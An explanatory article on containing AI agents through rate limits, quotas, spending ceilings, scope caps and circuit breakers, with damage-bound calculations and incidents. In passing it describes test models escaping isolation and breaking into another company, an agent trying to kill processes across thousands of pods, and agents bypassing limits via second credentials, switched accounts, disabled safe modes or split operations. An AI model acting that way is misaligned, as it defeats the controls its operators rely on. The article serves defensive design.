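# Rate limits, circuit breakers and damage caps for AI agents

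## Why limit the number of actions instead of checking each one

Rate limits, circuit breakers and damage caps are rules that fix in advance how much an AI agent can do before software stops it. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The rules limit quantities, such as emails per hour, dollars per day or customer records per operation, regardless of whether any particular step is wise. Network engineers, cloud providers and stock exchanges used similar limits long before AI agents existed.

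An agent works in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, then outputs the name of a tool and the details of a request, such as a $60 refund on an order. Other software runs the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to produce the next output. An action is one call to a tool or service that reads, changes, sends or buys something. To act on a company's payment system, the agent also needs a credential, which is a key, token or card that authorizes its requests. The payment system checks the credential but has no access to the reasoning behind the request, so an agent with a valid credential can repeat a mistake as fast as the system accepts calls.

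Definitions differ over how much human approval an agent may still involve. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI for running networks and data centres, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) count a system as agentic if it tracks its state across steps, selects tools and carries out multi-step plans, "possibly with human approval at selected stages". Speed largely determines which stages a person can usefully approve.

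### Approval at machine speed

Suppose an agent takes two actions a second and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge one. The agent can take 60 actions in the time it takes to review one. If it has to wait for each verdict, it runs at about a sixtieth of its normal speed. Otherwise, the company needs 60 reviewers working in parallel to keep up.

People who face a long queue of approval requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show inattention, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor put 1,053 paid professional testers through a coding session and swap one ordinary prompt for a clearly dangerous command.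 Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the study in support of a feature that replaces the prompts. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, so a careful engineer may well do better. But the decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

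Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run without prompts, which the paper attributes to the burden of answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user had to guess what it would do.

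Standing rules do not solve this problem if they send the difficult cases back to a person. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested policies that users wrote in advance, which could include an "ask" rule that left the decision until the agent made its request. Under these policies, 148 actions that overstepped the task still went through. Users approved 133 of them at the prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically.

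A second AI model can do the checking instead, and it does not tire. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the same study, far more than the testers did, but it let 116 through. That may be an acceptable risk for a single command, but an agent that repeats a mistake sends the checker nearly the same request each time. A checker that approves the first wrongful refund will quite likely approve the hundredth, so someone still has to limit the number of refunds.

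*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which class of actions a machine may take at speed, and within what bounds. The machine takes actions inside this "action envelope" at once, and people audit them afterwards. Any other action waits for approval or is unavailable. The envelope includes only actions that the organisation can reverse in tolerable time. Anthropic's data give this approach some support, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to use their judgement when questions are larger and less frequent, as they are when someone sets a limit on volume.

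### The kinds of limit

A rate limit caps the number of actions per unit of time, usually with a burst allowance, the number of actions the agent may take at once before the steady rate applies. A quota caps the total number of actions over a long period or a whole task, however slowly the agent takes them. A spending ceiling caps the money spent, after which the system refuses further paid calls. A scope cap limits how many records, recipients, machines or dollars one operation may affect. A circuit breaker automatically halts activity when a measured signal, such as the share of failed calls, crosses a threshold. A cell is an isolated copy of a service, or an isolated share of accounts and data, whose failure does not spread to the rest.

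A company can enforce several of these controls at a gateway, a server that every agent request must pass through and that can count, refuse or record requests.

One kind of limit cannot replace another. A cap of $200 on each refund still permits any number of $200 refunds. *RATION* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may access, extracts two kinds of limit from a user's instructions. Per-action limits cap the value of a single call, and total limits cap the number of calls or their accumulated value. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents that manage servers, gives each agent and session separate budgets for tool calls, changes per time window, use of the AI model and money. These budgets supplement human approval, which the design still requires for changes to live systems. It forbids deletion on those systems altogether.

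Several large and mid-sized US banks now limit how long an AI agent can keep working and how much work it can do, according to unnamed sources cited by the Hindustan Times. The banks tightened control of their own agents after models under test at OpenAI escaped their isolation in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

### The damage bound

Limits on volume let a company calculate the worst loss in advance. When an agent starts to go wrong, a person or a monitor notices after a detection time Td, and the order to stop takes effect after a further stopping time Ts. The agent therefore keeps acting for Td + Ts after it starts to go wrong.

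We can find how many actions fit into that time by treating the gateway as a store of permits. The store holds at most b permits (the burst allowance) and refills at rate r, and each action uses one permit. Over any period of length T, the agent can spend the permits already in the store, at most b, and those that arrive during the period, at most r × T. It can therefore take at most b + r × T actions. This reasoning comes from network engineering, where the store is called a token bucket (the next section covers it and other ways of counting). *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements* (Shenker and Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard, defines r and b for data traffic, and *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging* (Aboul-Magd) gives the same limit for any interval of length T.

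Let h be the most harm that one action can do. With T equal to Td + Ts, the loss obeys

loss ≤ h × (b + r × (Td + Ts))

This is the worst case, in which every action in the period is wrong and does the most damage an action can, so the actual loss will usually be smaller.

A quota of Q actions can lower the bound, because the agent cannot exceed Q however long the fault lasts. So can a cell that holds a total value V, since the agent cannot lose what is not there. The smallest of the three figures applies:

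loss ≤ the least of V, h × Q, and h × (b + r × (Td + Ts))

A company has less control over detection time than over any other term in the first formula. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents whose owner could tolerate $250,000 of exposure to loss, with a circuit breaker that halted all the agents once the observed loss reached that figure. When the breaker detected losses instantly, the final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of 50 ticks, in a simulated period of 1,000, it was 2.2 times, because purchases that nobody could fully undo had gone through in the meantime.

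### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to $200 each, with a burst allowance of 20 refunds and a steady rate of 10 a minute. A faulty instruction causes it to refund orders that do not qualify. Staff notice after 12 minutes, and stopping the agent takes another minute. In that time it can issue at most 20 + 10 × 13 = 150 refunds, so the company can lose at most $30,000.

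A quota of 100 refunds limits the loss to $20,000. An agent working at full speed would use up that quota in eight minutes, four minutes before anyone noticed the fault. If the agent can draw only on an account that holds $8,000, the maximum loss falls to $8,000, and the account could be empty after two minutes.

| Limits in force | Most refunds at $200 | Most money lost |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the agent at two refunds a second for 13 minutes | 1,560 | $312,000 |
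| Burst allowance of 20, rate of 10 a minute | 150 | $30,000 |
| The same, with a quota of 100 | 100 | $20,000 |
| The same, with an account that holds $8,000 | 40 | $8,000 |

Each extra minute before the stop adds ten refunds, or $2,000, to the rate-limited total. Halving the detection time to six minutes cuts that total to $18,000, and halving the rate to five refunds a minute cuts it to $17,000. A company that cannot notice faults sooner can therefore get about the same protection by slowing the agent down.

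The rate limit alone does not cap the total. If the fault began at night and went unnoticed for eight hours, the same formula would allow 4,830 refunds and a loss of $966,000. The quota would limit the loss to $20,000 if it did not reset overnight, and the account would limit the loss to $8,000 if nothing topped it up automatically.

Lower limits can block proper refunds, because the gateway cannot distinguish them from wrongful ones. Once the agent has used its quota, even the customer with a broken kettle gets no refund. Such a refusal is a false trip, a halt that stops legitimate work. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the designer's task as finding the tightest containment in which the agent can still do its job.

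These limits also don't improve the agent's decisions. Every wrongful refund that fits under the limits still goes through. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks in AI applications, classifies rate limiting as a way to limit damage rather than prevent it. The entry says rate limiting improves the chance that monitoring will discover the trouble before the harm is great. For prevention, it recommends fewer tools, narrower permissions and human approval of high-impact actions.

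### What the bound assumes

The formula needs a true value for h. In the example, the payment system itself must refuse any refund above $200, because the agent might not follow an instruction to stay under that amount. Many tools have no such maximum until someone builds one. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which its servers run programs, before a checker stopped it. A rate limit that counted this as one action would not have prevented it, so scope caps on single operations need separate treatment.

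It is safer to set h at the full $200 than to reduce it for money the company expects to get back. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, rate agents that make binding commitments to customers, including refunds, as hard to reverse, because a commitment is hard to retract even when the payment itself is not. Recovery can also fail for many actions at once. In their simulation, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler first assumed that buyers would recover 75% of a purchase on average and charged each purchase against a shared budget at 52% of its value, which was cautious under that assumption. When a common shock cut recovery to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the accounts still showed the fleet within its budget.

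The bound also depends on every action passing through the counter. If an agent has a second credential or finds a route around the gateway, it can take actions that aren't counted. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal, so searching for another route is ordinary behaviour. Separate counters weaken the bound as well. Fifty refund agents with separate limits could each lose $30,000, or $1.5 million in total, if one faulty instruction reached them all.

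Finally, the stop has to work within Ts. Refunds already in a queue may still go out after the agent has halted, and the agent may have started other programs that keep running without it. The banks in the Hindustan Times account are reviewing their "kill switches" to make sure they can disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it created. If the stop fails, the rate limit still allows ten refunds a minute, and the loss continues until the quota or the account balance runs out.

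## How a rate limit counts and refuses actions

A limit of "10 refunds a minute" doesn't specify how the gateway should count refunds. The gateway could count from the start of each clock minute, count over the last 60 seconds, or issue permits at a steady pace. These methods allow about the same number of actions over a day but very different numbers within a few seconds.

### Fixed and sliding windows

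The simplest method is the fixed window. The gateway keeps a counter for each agent, adds one for every action it lets through, and resets it to zero at the start of each minute. Once the counter reaches the limit N, the gateway refuses further actions until the next reset.

A fixed window of N actions a minute is weak at the boundary between two windows, where it admits up to 2N actions within seconds. Suppose the limit is 10 refunds a minute and an agent issues 10 in the last two seconds before 12:01. The counter then returns to zero, and the agent issues 10 more in the next two seconds, making 20 refunds in four seconds.

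*Rate Limiting Strategies*, part of the documentation for the Python library `limits`, describes a window that starts at the first request instead of at a fixed clock time. This barely reduces the burst an agent can produce. Under a limit of 10 refunds a minute, an agent can issue one refund, wait 58 seconds, issue nine more, and then issue another 10 once the window resets, which makes 19 refunds within seconds.

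An exact method is to record the time of every action and count those in the last 60 seconds, so that no 60-second period can contain more than N actions. Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* explains that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, decided against this method because a limit of 5,000 requests an hour could mean storing and checking thousands of timestamps for every visitor. A refund agent limited to 10 refunds a minute needs only ten stored timestamps, so the exact method is practical for most actions that can do serious damage.

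Cloudflare chose an approximation, the sliding window counter, which stores only two totals: one for the current minute and one for the minute before. Desgats gives the example of a client with a limit of 50 requests a minute. It made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is

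42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5

One more request would take the client over the limit. In a test on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of them. The test used ordinary web traffic, and the formula assumes that the previous minute's requests arrived evenly. An agent limited to 50 requests a minute could send all 50 in the last second of one minute and another 48 by the 58th second of the next, for a total of 98 in under a minute. The estimate falls gradually, so the agent would have to spread out those 48 requests rather than send them in a second burst.

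### The token bucket

The token bucket is the store of permits behind the damage bound, with burst allowance b and refill rate r. When a request arrives, the gateway first updates the number of permits, or tokens, in the bucket:

tokens = the smaller of b and (tokens + r × time since the last update)

If the bucket then holds at least one token, the gateway removes one and lets the action through. Otherwise it refuses.

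AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon ECS API* describes a rate limit used by Amazon ECS, a cloud service that runs customers' programs. Requests to read the state of a group of servers draw on a bucket of 50 tokens that refills at 20 a second, so a client can send 50 requests at once and then continue at 20 a second. If the client pauses, an empty bucket refills in 2.5 seconds. Tokens that arrive at a full bucket are lost, so a client can't save up more than 50 by staying idle.

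An agent can take at most b + r × t actions in any interval of length t, no matter when the interval begins. *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard, applies this limit to data traffic "over all time periods". The refund agent can issue 20 refunds at once and then one every six seconds.

Over long periods, a fixed window is about as strict as a token bucket. Thirteen minutes can overlap 14 clock minutes, so a fixed window of 10 a minute admits up to 140 refunds in that time, the same as a token bucket with b = 10 and r = 10 a minute. In the first few seconds, however, the fixed window can admit 20 refunds and the bucket about 10. The bucket also lets a company set the burst separately from the steady rate, although Desgats considers this a drawback because the two settings are hard to tune.

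The bound holds only if the gateway checks the bucket and removes the token in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together can both go through on the last token. Cloudflare updates its counters in the background to avoid slowing visitors down, so some excess requests can get through before a block takes effect. A website can absorb a few extra page loads, but a gateway for refunds or deletions should take the token before it forwards the action.

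### A cap on actions in progress

A concurrency cap limits how many actions can be under way at once. The gateway adds one to a counter when an action starts and subtracts one when it ends. Tarjan's *Scaling your API with rate limiters* describes the version the payments company Stripe built for slow, resource-intensive requests, and gives a cap of 20 requests in progress per user as an example. Users had been retrying requests before the first attempt finished, which slowed the system further.

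A concurrency cap limits how many actions run at once, so it is a weak limit on the rate of quick actions. If each action takes d seconds, a cap of C allows C / d actions a second. A cap of 20 allows 40 reports a minute if each takes 30 seconds, but 2,400 refunds a minute if each takes half a second.

A cap on simultaneous actions limits what can still happen after a stop. If the gateway closes while 20 refunds are in progress, at most 20 more can complete, at a cost of up to $4,000. Each slot also needs a time limit, because an action that hangs would otherwise occupy it indefinitely. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, which covers agents that work on software projects, combines a limit of one agent job at a time for each AI engine with a default timeout of 20 minutes on the agent's step.

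### Weights and several windows

If every action uses one token, a deletion counts the same as a search. Weighted counting takes more tokens for actions that can do more harm. If a read uses 1 token and a delete uses 50, a bucket of 100 tokens allows 100 reads, two deletes, or 50 reads and one delete. The idea comes from networking, where a packet of size S removes S tokens, as *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* explains. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* describes a similar system for programs that use the code-hosting service. Most reads use 1 point and most changes and deletions use 5, with a limit of 900 points a minute for any one type of request, which allows 900 reads or 180 changes.

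An action's weight can also be its dollar value. With a bucket of $1,000 that refills at $500 a minute, a faulty refund agent can pay out at most $7,500 in 13 minutes, whether it makes a few large refunds or many small ones. The bucket must be at least as large as the largest permitted action, or that action can never go through. A minimum weight per action is also useful, because a flood of one-cent refunds would otherwise use very little of the bucket. Wroclawski's standard likewise counts every packet below a minimum size as if it were that size.

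A limit shared across all actions still lets an agent use the whole allowance on the most harmful one. Giving each type of action its own limit prevents that. Amazon ECS, for example, allows a burst of only five deletions of task definitions, the templates for running programs, and then one a second, which is still 86,400 a day. AWS sets these limits to keep the service fast and fair for its customers, so a company that wants to contain an agent has to add much lower limits of its own.

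Most services apply limits over several time windows at once, and an action must stay within all of them. GitHub generally allows 80 content-creating requests a minute, but only 500 an hour. A program sending 80 a minute reaches the hourly limit in just over six minutes. Without the hourly limit, it could make 4,800 requests in an hour.

A limit over a long window needs a second limit over a short one to prevent bursts. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, gives the example of 10,000 units per 1,000 seconds. That averages 10 a second, but a client could use most of it almost at once. For a refund agent, a company might allow one refund a second, 40 an hour and 100 a day. The per-second limit restrains bursts, the hourly limit gives staff time to notice a fault, and the daily limit is a quota that limits the day's loss.

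### Refusing, queueing and slowing down

When an agent reaches a limit, the gateway can refuse the action, hold it until the limit allows it, or slow the agent down. Web services usually refuse. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines the standard response, status code 429 ("Too Many Requests"), which can include how long to wait before trying again.

Queueing suits work that can wait. Arch Linux's *TC(8)*, a manual for network traffic control, describes a token bucket that holds up to a set number of packets when it runs out of tokens. AWS offers message queues to smooth out uneven traffic. A queue can keep releasing wrongful refunds after the agent has halted, so whoever stops the agent also needs to empty the queue.

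A gateway can slow an agent down by putting a fixed delay between actions. GitHub waits 10 seconds between assignments of work to agents, so five assignments take about 40 seconds. It waits 5 seconds between launches of other workflows, and users cannot turn off either delay. The delays prevent a burst without producing an error that the agent might mishandle.

### Retries and backoff

An agent that retries immediately after a refusal adds load to the gateway. If it has to wait 60 seconds but resends the request ten times a second, the gateway must handle 600 requests for one action. A hundred such agents would send 60,000. GitHub warns that it may ban programs that keep sending requests while rate-limited.

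Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry a failing call. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a chain of five services that each try a failing call three times, so the database at the end receives 3⁵ = 243 times the normal load. An agent adds another layer, because the model may call a tool again after the software beneath it has already retried. Amazon generally advises retrying at only one point in the chain.

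The standard remedy is exponential backoff, in which the maximum wait doubles after each failure. A random delay, called jitter, keeps clients from all returning at the same moment. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the formula for its current client software, which developers must for now switch on themselves. After a refusal for exceeding a rate limit, the wait is

delay = random number between 0 and 1 × the smaller of 20 seconds and (1 second × 2^k)

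where k is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. The maximum wait is therefore one second, then two, four, eight and 16, and 20 from then on. If a service refuses 1,000 clients at the same moment, their first retries arrive spread over a second instead of all at once. The software makes only three attempts by default, and a separate token bucket stops retries altogether when too many fail.

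Backoff is designed for brief overloads. The two default retries take at most three seconds in total, so they don't help an agent that has reached its hourly limit 40 minutes before the limit resets.

Retrying after a timeout can repeat an action that has already happened. If a refund request times out, the refund may have gone through before the reply was lost, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice. Retrying a refund that the gateway refused doesn't carry this risk, because the refund did not happen. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the correct key on simulated software tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called an extra key an "Alternative key string", but in only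 10 of 40 when it called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 made no mistakes. Having ordinary code attach the key is safer than leaving the choice to the model.

### What the refusal should tell the agent

An ordinary program follows fixed rules for each error code, but an agent's next step depends heavily on the wording of the refusal. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested two messages on five OpenAI models in 24 rate-limit scenarios. When the message said only "Wait before retrying," the models completed the interrupted call in just 6% of trials on average. They usually gave up, so a limit that required a wait of only a few seconds became a false trip. When the message said to wait a few seconds and named the tool to call again, they completed the call in 88% of trials.

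The same instruction would be wrong when the agent has used up its quota. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out how the software that runs an agent's loop should respond when an AI provider refuses a request. If the wait is a minute or less, the software waits and retries. If it is longer, the software switches to another model or stops. If the plan's quota has run out, the software never retries on that account. It tries the next account, then a backup, and otherwise stops.

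Switching accounts is reasonable when the limit only rations computing power. When the limit exists to contain damage, a second account defeats it. The message therefore has to make clear which kind of limit the agent has reached. Polli and colleagues propose separate labels for an exceeded quota, a temporary shortage of capacity and abnormal usage. For the refund agent, the messages might be:

| Reason for the refusal | Instruction | Possible message |
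|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Wait | "Wait 6 seconds, then call the refund tool again for this order." |
| Quota used up | Stop | "No refunds remain for this task. Do not retry or use another account. List the unpaid orders and finish." |
| Unusual pattern | Ask a person | "Refunds are paused. Send this order to the duty manager and wait for a decision." |

The refusal message only guides the agent, so the gateway must keep refusing even if the agent ignores it. A detailed message can also help an attacker who controls the agent, because knowing the exact limit lets the attacker stay just below it. GitHub keeps some of its limits secret, and for some others it gives programs no way to check how close they are to the limit.

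### The slow loop

A faulty agent can also stay below a rate limit by accident. Suppose it makes one harmful call every 20 seconds. That is three a minute, so a gateway with a limit of 10 a minute never refuses it, and it makes 4,320 calls in a day. If each call wrongly refunds $200, the company loses $864,000 that day.

A token bucket would not stop the loop either. At 10 tokens a minute, more than three arrive between calls, so the bucket refills before each one. GitHub's limits of 80 a minute and 500 an hour would also let the loop through. Cutting the limit to two calls a minute would block a third of the loop's calls, but the other 2,880 a day would still succeed, and the agent could no longer handle a busy period.

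Backoff by itself can produce a loop of repeated refunds. If the payment system pays each refund but its replies never arrive, an agent with no idempotency key and no maximum number of attempts will keep retrying. With a random wait of up to 20 seconds, the average wait is about 10 seconds, so the refund is paid again about six times a minute.

Only a limit on the total stops the loop. The quota of 100 refunds runs out after 33 minutes, and a spending ceiling of $20,000 stops the agent at the same point. A 20-minute timeout would also limit the total, ending the loop after 60 calls, as long as nothing restarts the agent.

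The quota must not reset while the fault continues. A quota of 100 refunds a day gives the agent a new allowance every midnight, so a loop that starts on Friday evening can cost $60,000 by the end of Sunday.

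## Caps on how much one operation may change

A rate limiter counts calls, so an agent limited to one deletion call a day could still use that call to empty the customer table. A call that deletes a million rows uses one token, the same as a call that deletes one row. Making deletions use more tokens than reads doesn't solve this, because the number of tokens still depends on the type of call and not on how many rows it deletes.

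A scope cap closes this gap by limiting what each call can affect. It also gives the damage bound a reliable value for h, the most harm one action can do.

### Counting rows before the change is final

A gateway can cap how many rows an agent's statement can change by running it in a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can undo until the gateway commits them. After running the statement, the gateway checks how many rows the database reports as affected. If the number is within the cap, the gateway commits the change. Otherwise, it rolls back the transaction, which undoes the change.

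Suppose an agent has to delete one closed account from a table of 80,000 customers, but leaves out the condition that identifies the account. Its delete statement then applies to every row. The database reports 80,000 deletions, which exceeds the gateway's cap of 100, so the gateway refuses the statement and no records are lost. The gateway should refuse the whole statement instead of deleting the first 100 rows, because a partial deletion still destroys 100 customer records, and an agent that finds 79,900 rows left may run the statement again.

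The agent must not be able to commit the transaction itself, so the gateway should accept only one statement at a time. It also has to block commands that take effect immediately and can't be rolled back, such as TRUNCATE, which empties a table, and DROP, which removes it, in MySQL. Rows changed in linked tables need a separate count. If deleting 50 customers automatically deletes their 4,000 orders, the database may report only 50 deleted rows.

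A very large deletion can also delay other users while the transaction is open. It takes less work to count the matching rows first and refuse an oversized request without running it. The check inside the transaction is still necessary, because the table can change between the count and the deletion.

### Refusing statements with no selective condition

The MySQL manual recommends a simpler check to beginners, called safe-updates mode, which a user can switch on with the option `--i-am-a-dummy`. In this mode, the database refuses an update or deletion unless the statement identifies rows by a key (an indexed column, such as the customer number) or sets a maximum number of rows. It would refuse the faulty deletion above.

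This checks the form of the statement, so it doesn't cap the damage. A condition such as "customer number greater than 0" uses the key and matches every customer. A maximum of one million rows also satisfies the rule. The mode can also refuse a harmless statement. If a table stores customer codes as text and the statement compares them with the number 2222, MySQL may be unable to use the index, in which case it returns an error even if only one row matches.

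Safe-updates mode does not check TRUNCATE. sanctum.geek.nz's *Safe MySQL updates* recommends the command to people who want to empty a table, since they are unlikely to type it by accident. That is reasonable for a person, but an agent whose deletion has just failed could well try TRUNCATE next. The agent could also turn safe-updates mode off, because it is a setting of the agent's own connection.

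Safe-updates mode also limits reads to 1,000 rows unless the statement sets its own maximum. This restricts how much data an agent can export by accident. But the database shortens the result instead of refusing the request, so an agent that receives 1,000 of 5,000 customers might treat them as the full list. An export cap is safer if it returns an error with the true total.

### Stopping a mass deletion before it starts

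Many companies keep a directory of staff accounts on their own servers and use Microsoft Entra Connect to copy it to Microsoft's cloud. If an administrator excludes a department from copying, the software marks all of that department's cloud accounts for deletion. A small settings change can therefore lock out a large part of the company.

Microsoft's *How to prevent accidental deletions* describes a default limit of 500 deletions per export. An export that exceeds the limit stops before it deletes anything, and Microsoft emails the administrator. In a related service that creates and removes accounts in other applications, an administrator must explicitly allow any deletions above the limit.

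The threshold also stops deletions that people intend. Wesselius (2016) had deselected parts of a directory that contained over 600 users and expected their cloud accounts to disappear, but nothing happened. He forced a full synchronisation and restarted the server before he noticed the status "stopped-deletion-threshold-exceeded". This false trip took so long to diagnose because the explanation was in a window he had not checked. Microsoft lets administrators turn the threshold off for a single export, but advises companies that often make large deletions to raise it instead.

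### Absolute and percentage caps

A company with 400 accounts could lose all of them in one export without reaching a cap of 500, which is presumably why Microsoft tells customers to set the number to fit their size. A percentage cap adjusts to size automatically, but it can allow a lot of damage in a large table.

| Cap on one deletion | Most rows lost from a table of 200 | Most rows lost from a table of 2,000,000 |
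|---|---|---|
| 500 rows | 200 (all of them) | 500 |
| 5% of the table | 10 | 100,000 |
| The smaller of the two | 10 | 500 |

Using the smaller figure protects both tables. Entra Connect appears to have settings for both a percentage cap and a count cap, since the settings Tajran reproduces include a percentage threshold of 0 next to the count of 500.

A percentage cap can block every deletion from a very small table unless it always allows at least one row. Five per cent of 12 rows, for example, is only 0.6. Repeated deletions are a greater problem. If each one may remove 5% of the remaining rows, 14 deletions can remove more than half the table. A daily percentage limit should therefore use the table's size at the start of the day.

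### Recipients and dollars

An email cap should count the people who will receive the message, not the addresses on it. An address such as "all-staff" can reach 8,000 people, so the gateway has to expand mailing lists before counting recipients.

Payments are easier to check because the request usually includes the amount. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) write such limits as rules that a program can test against a record of the agent's actions. Their examples include limits on the size of each payment, the number of actions and the cumulative amount. In their design, the program runs the test after the agent has acted, and a violation entitles the user to compensation. A gateway can apply the same test before a payment goes through.

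An agent called Lobstar Wilde shows what a missing cap can cost. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, its developer, Pash, explains that he gave it a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and sent the wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens at a time and giving them to people who asked for money.

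Then the agent's session crashed. Pash started a new one, which had no record of the 5% holding. When a stranger asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It treated all 52 million tokens in the wallet as the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

Pash puts the tokens' value at roughly $450,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives about $441,000, and Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives roughly $250,000. The recipient reportedly sold them for around $40,000 because there were too few buyers. Finance Magnates also describes the error differently, as a transfer of a thousand times the intended number of tokens.

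A cap of $500 per transfer would have stopped the payment under any of these accounts, since even at $40,000 it was 80 times the cap. The agent's usual gifts would still have gone through. The wallet software would have had to enforce the cap, because the agent was wrong about how much it was sending. A dollar cap also depends on the token's price, which is unreliable for a new token that few people trade. A second cap of 1% of the wallet's holdings would have blocked this transfer at any price. It would still have allowed a $300 gift from a holding of $450,000, which is less than 0.1%.

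### Keeping enough machines running

For servers, the number that remain often matters more than the number removed. A minimum-capacity floor refuses any removal that would leave too few:

servers running − servers to remove ≥ minimum needed

If a service has 40 servers and needs 30, an agent can remove at most 10. If only 32 are running, it can remove at most 2.

Amazon added a floor of this kind after a failure of S3, a storage service that many websites depend on. According to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time on 28 February 2017, an authorised employee was following an established procedure to remove a few servers from a system used in billing. The employee mistyped one input, and the command removed more servers than intended.

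Those servers also supported two other systems, one that tracked the location of every stored object in the region and one that allocated space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which neither had undergone in the larger regions for many years. S3 was not operating normally again until 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command.

Amazon changed the removal tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a system below its minimum capacity. The slower pace is in effect a rate limit on servers rather than commands, and it gives staff time to notice a mistake. The capacity minimum would have stopped the 2017 command outright if it covered every system the servers supported. A minimum for the billing system alone might not have stopped it.

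A fixed cap on servers per command might also have worked, if Amazon had set it close to the small number that the procedure called for. Amazon hasn't published how many servers the command removed, so it is hard to say how low the cap would have needed to be. Unlike a per-command cap, a floor also stops a series of small removals, because each removal leaves fewer servers above the floor.

### Splitting and rolling totals

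An agent can get past a cap on single operations by dividing the work. Under a cap of 500 rows, 20 deletions of 499 rows each remove 9,980 rows, and the gateway never refuses one. A rate limit with a burst allowance of 20 would let all of them through at once. An agent can do this without bad intent. Programmers routinely delete rows in batches, and an agent that receives the message "maximum 500 rows" is likely to do the same. Under a $500 cap on transfers, Lobstar Wilde could likewise have split its one payment into 900 smaller ones.

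Entra Connect has the same weakness. It synchronises every 30 minutes, and Microsoft notes that the threshold applies to the deletions within that time. A fault that produced exactly 500 deletions in each cycle could remove 24,000 accounts in a day.

The remedy is a rolling total for each resource. Before each deletion, the gateway adds up the rows already deleted from that table over a recent period and checks that

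rows deleted in the last 24 hours + rows in this request ≤ R

With R set at 1,000, the first two deletions of 499 rows go through, for a total of 998. The gateway refuses the third, which would bring the total to 1,497. The gateway has to count deleted rows per table, not per agent or session. Otherwise, 20 agents could delete 499 rows each, or one agent could restart and reset its total to zero. A fault that lasts for days can still delete 1,000 rows every day, so the table may also need a weekly limit.

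In April 2022, Atlassian, which sells project management software, had an accident that only a running total of deletions could have contained. Its engineers meant to delete an outdated app from customers' sites. A site contains all of a customer's Atlassian products and their data. The team that requested the deletion supplied the sites' identifiers instead of the app's, and the deletion software accepted both kinds without warning. Over 23 minutes, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers (Atlassian, 2022).

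The script deleted the sites one after another, so a cap on each deletion would have made no difference. A general limit on deletions per run might not have helped either, because the engineers intended to delete hundreds of apps and would have set the limit high enough to allow it. A separate limit on deleted sites would have stopped the script, because the intended job didn't involve deleting any. At the script's average pace of 38 sites a minute, a limit of ten an hour would have stopped it after about 16 seconds.

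The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started, by which time it had deleted roughly 300 sites if it ran at a steady pace. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard process. The company began its major-incident procedure 16 minutes after the script finished.

The engineers first ran the script on 30 sites, and it worked correctly. This trial did not reveal the mistake because the identifiers for those sites dated from before the misunderstanding. A small first batch is useful only if its inputs come from the same source as the rest.

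The number of sites also made each one harder to recover. Atlassian knew how to restore a single site but had no process for restoring hundreds. Some customers waited up to 14 days, although the company says none lost more than five minutes of data. A cap of ten sites would have reduced the harm more than proportionally, because staff could have restored ten sites with the methods they already had.

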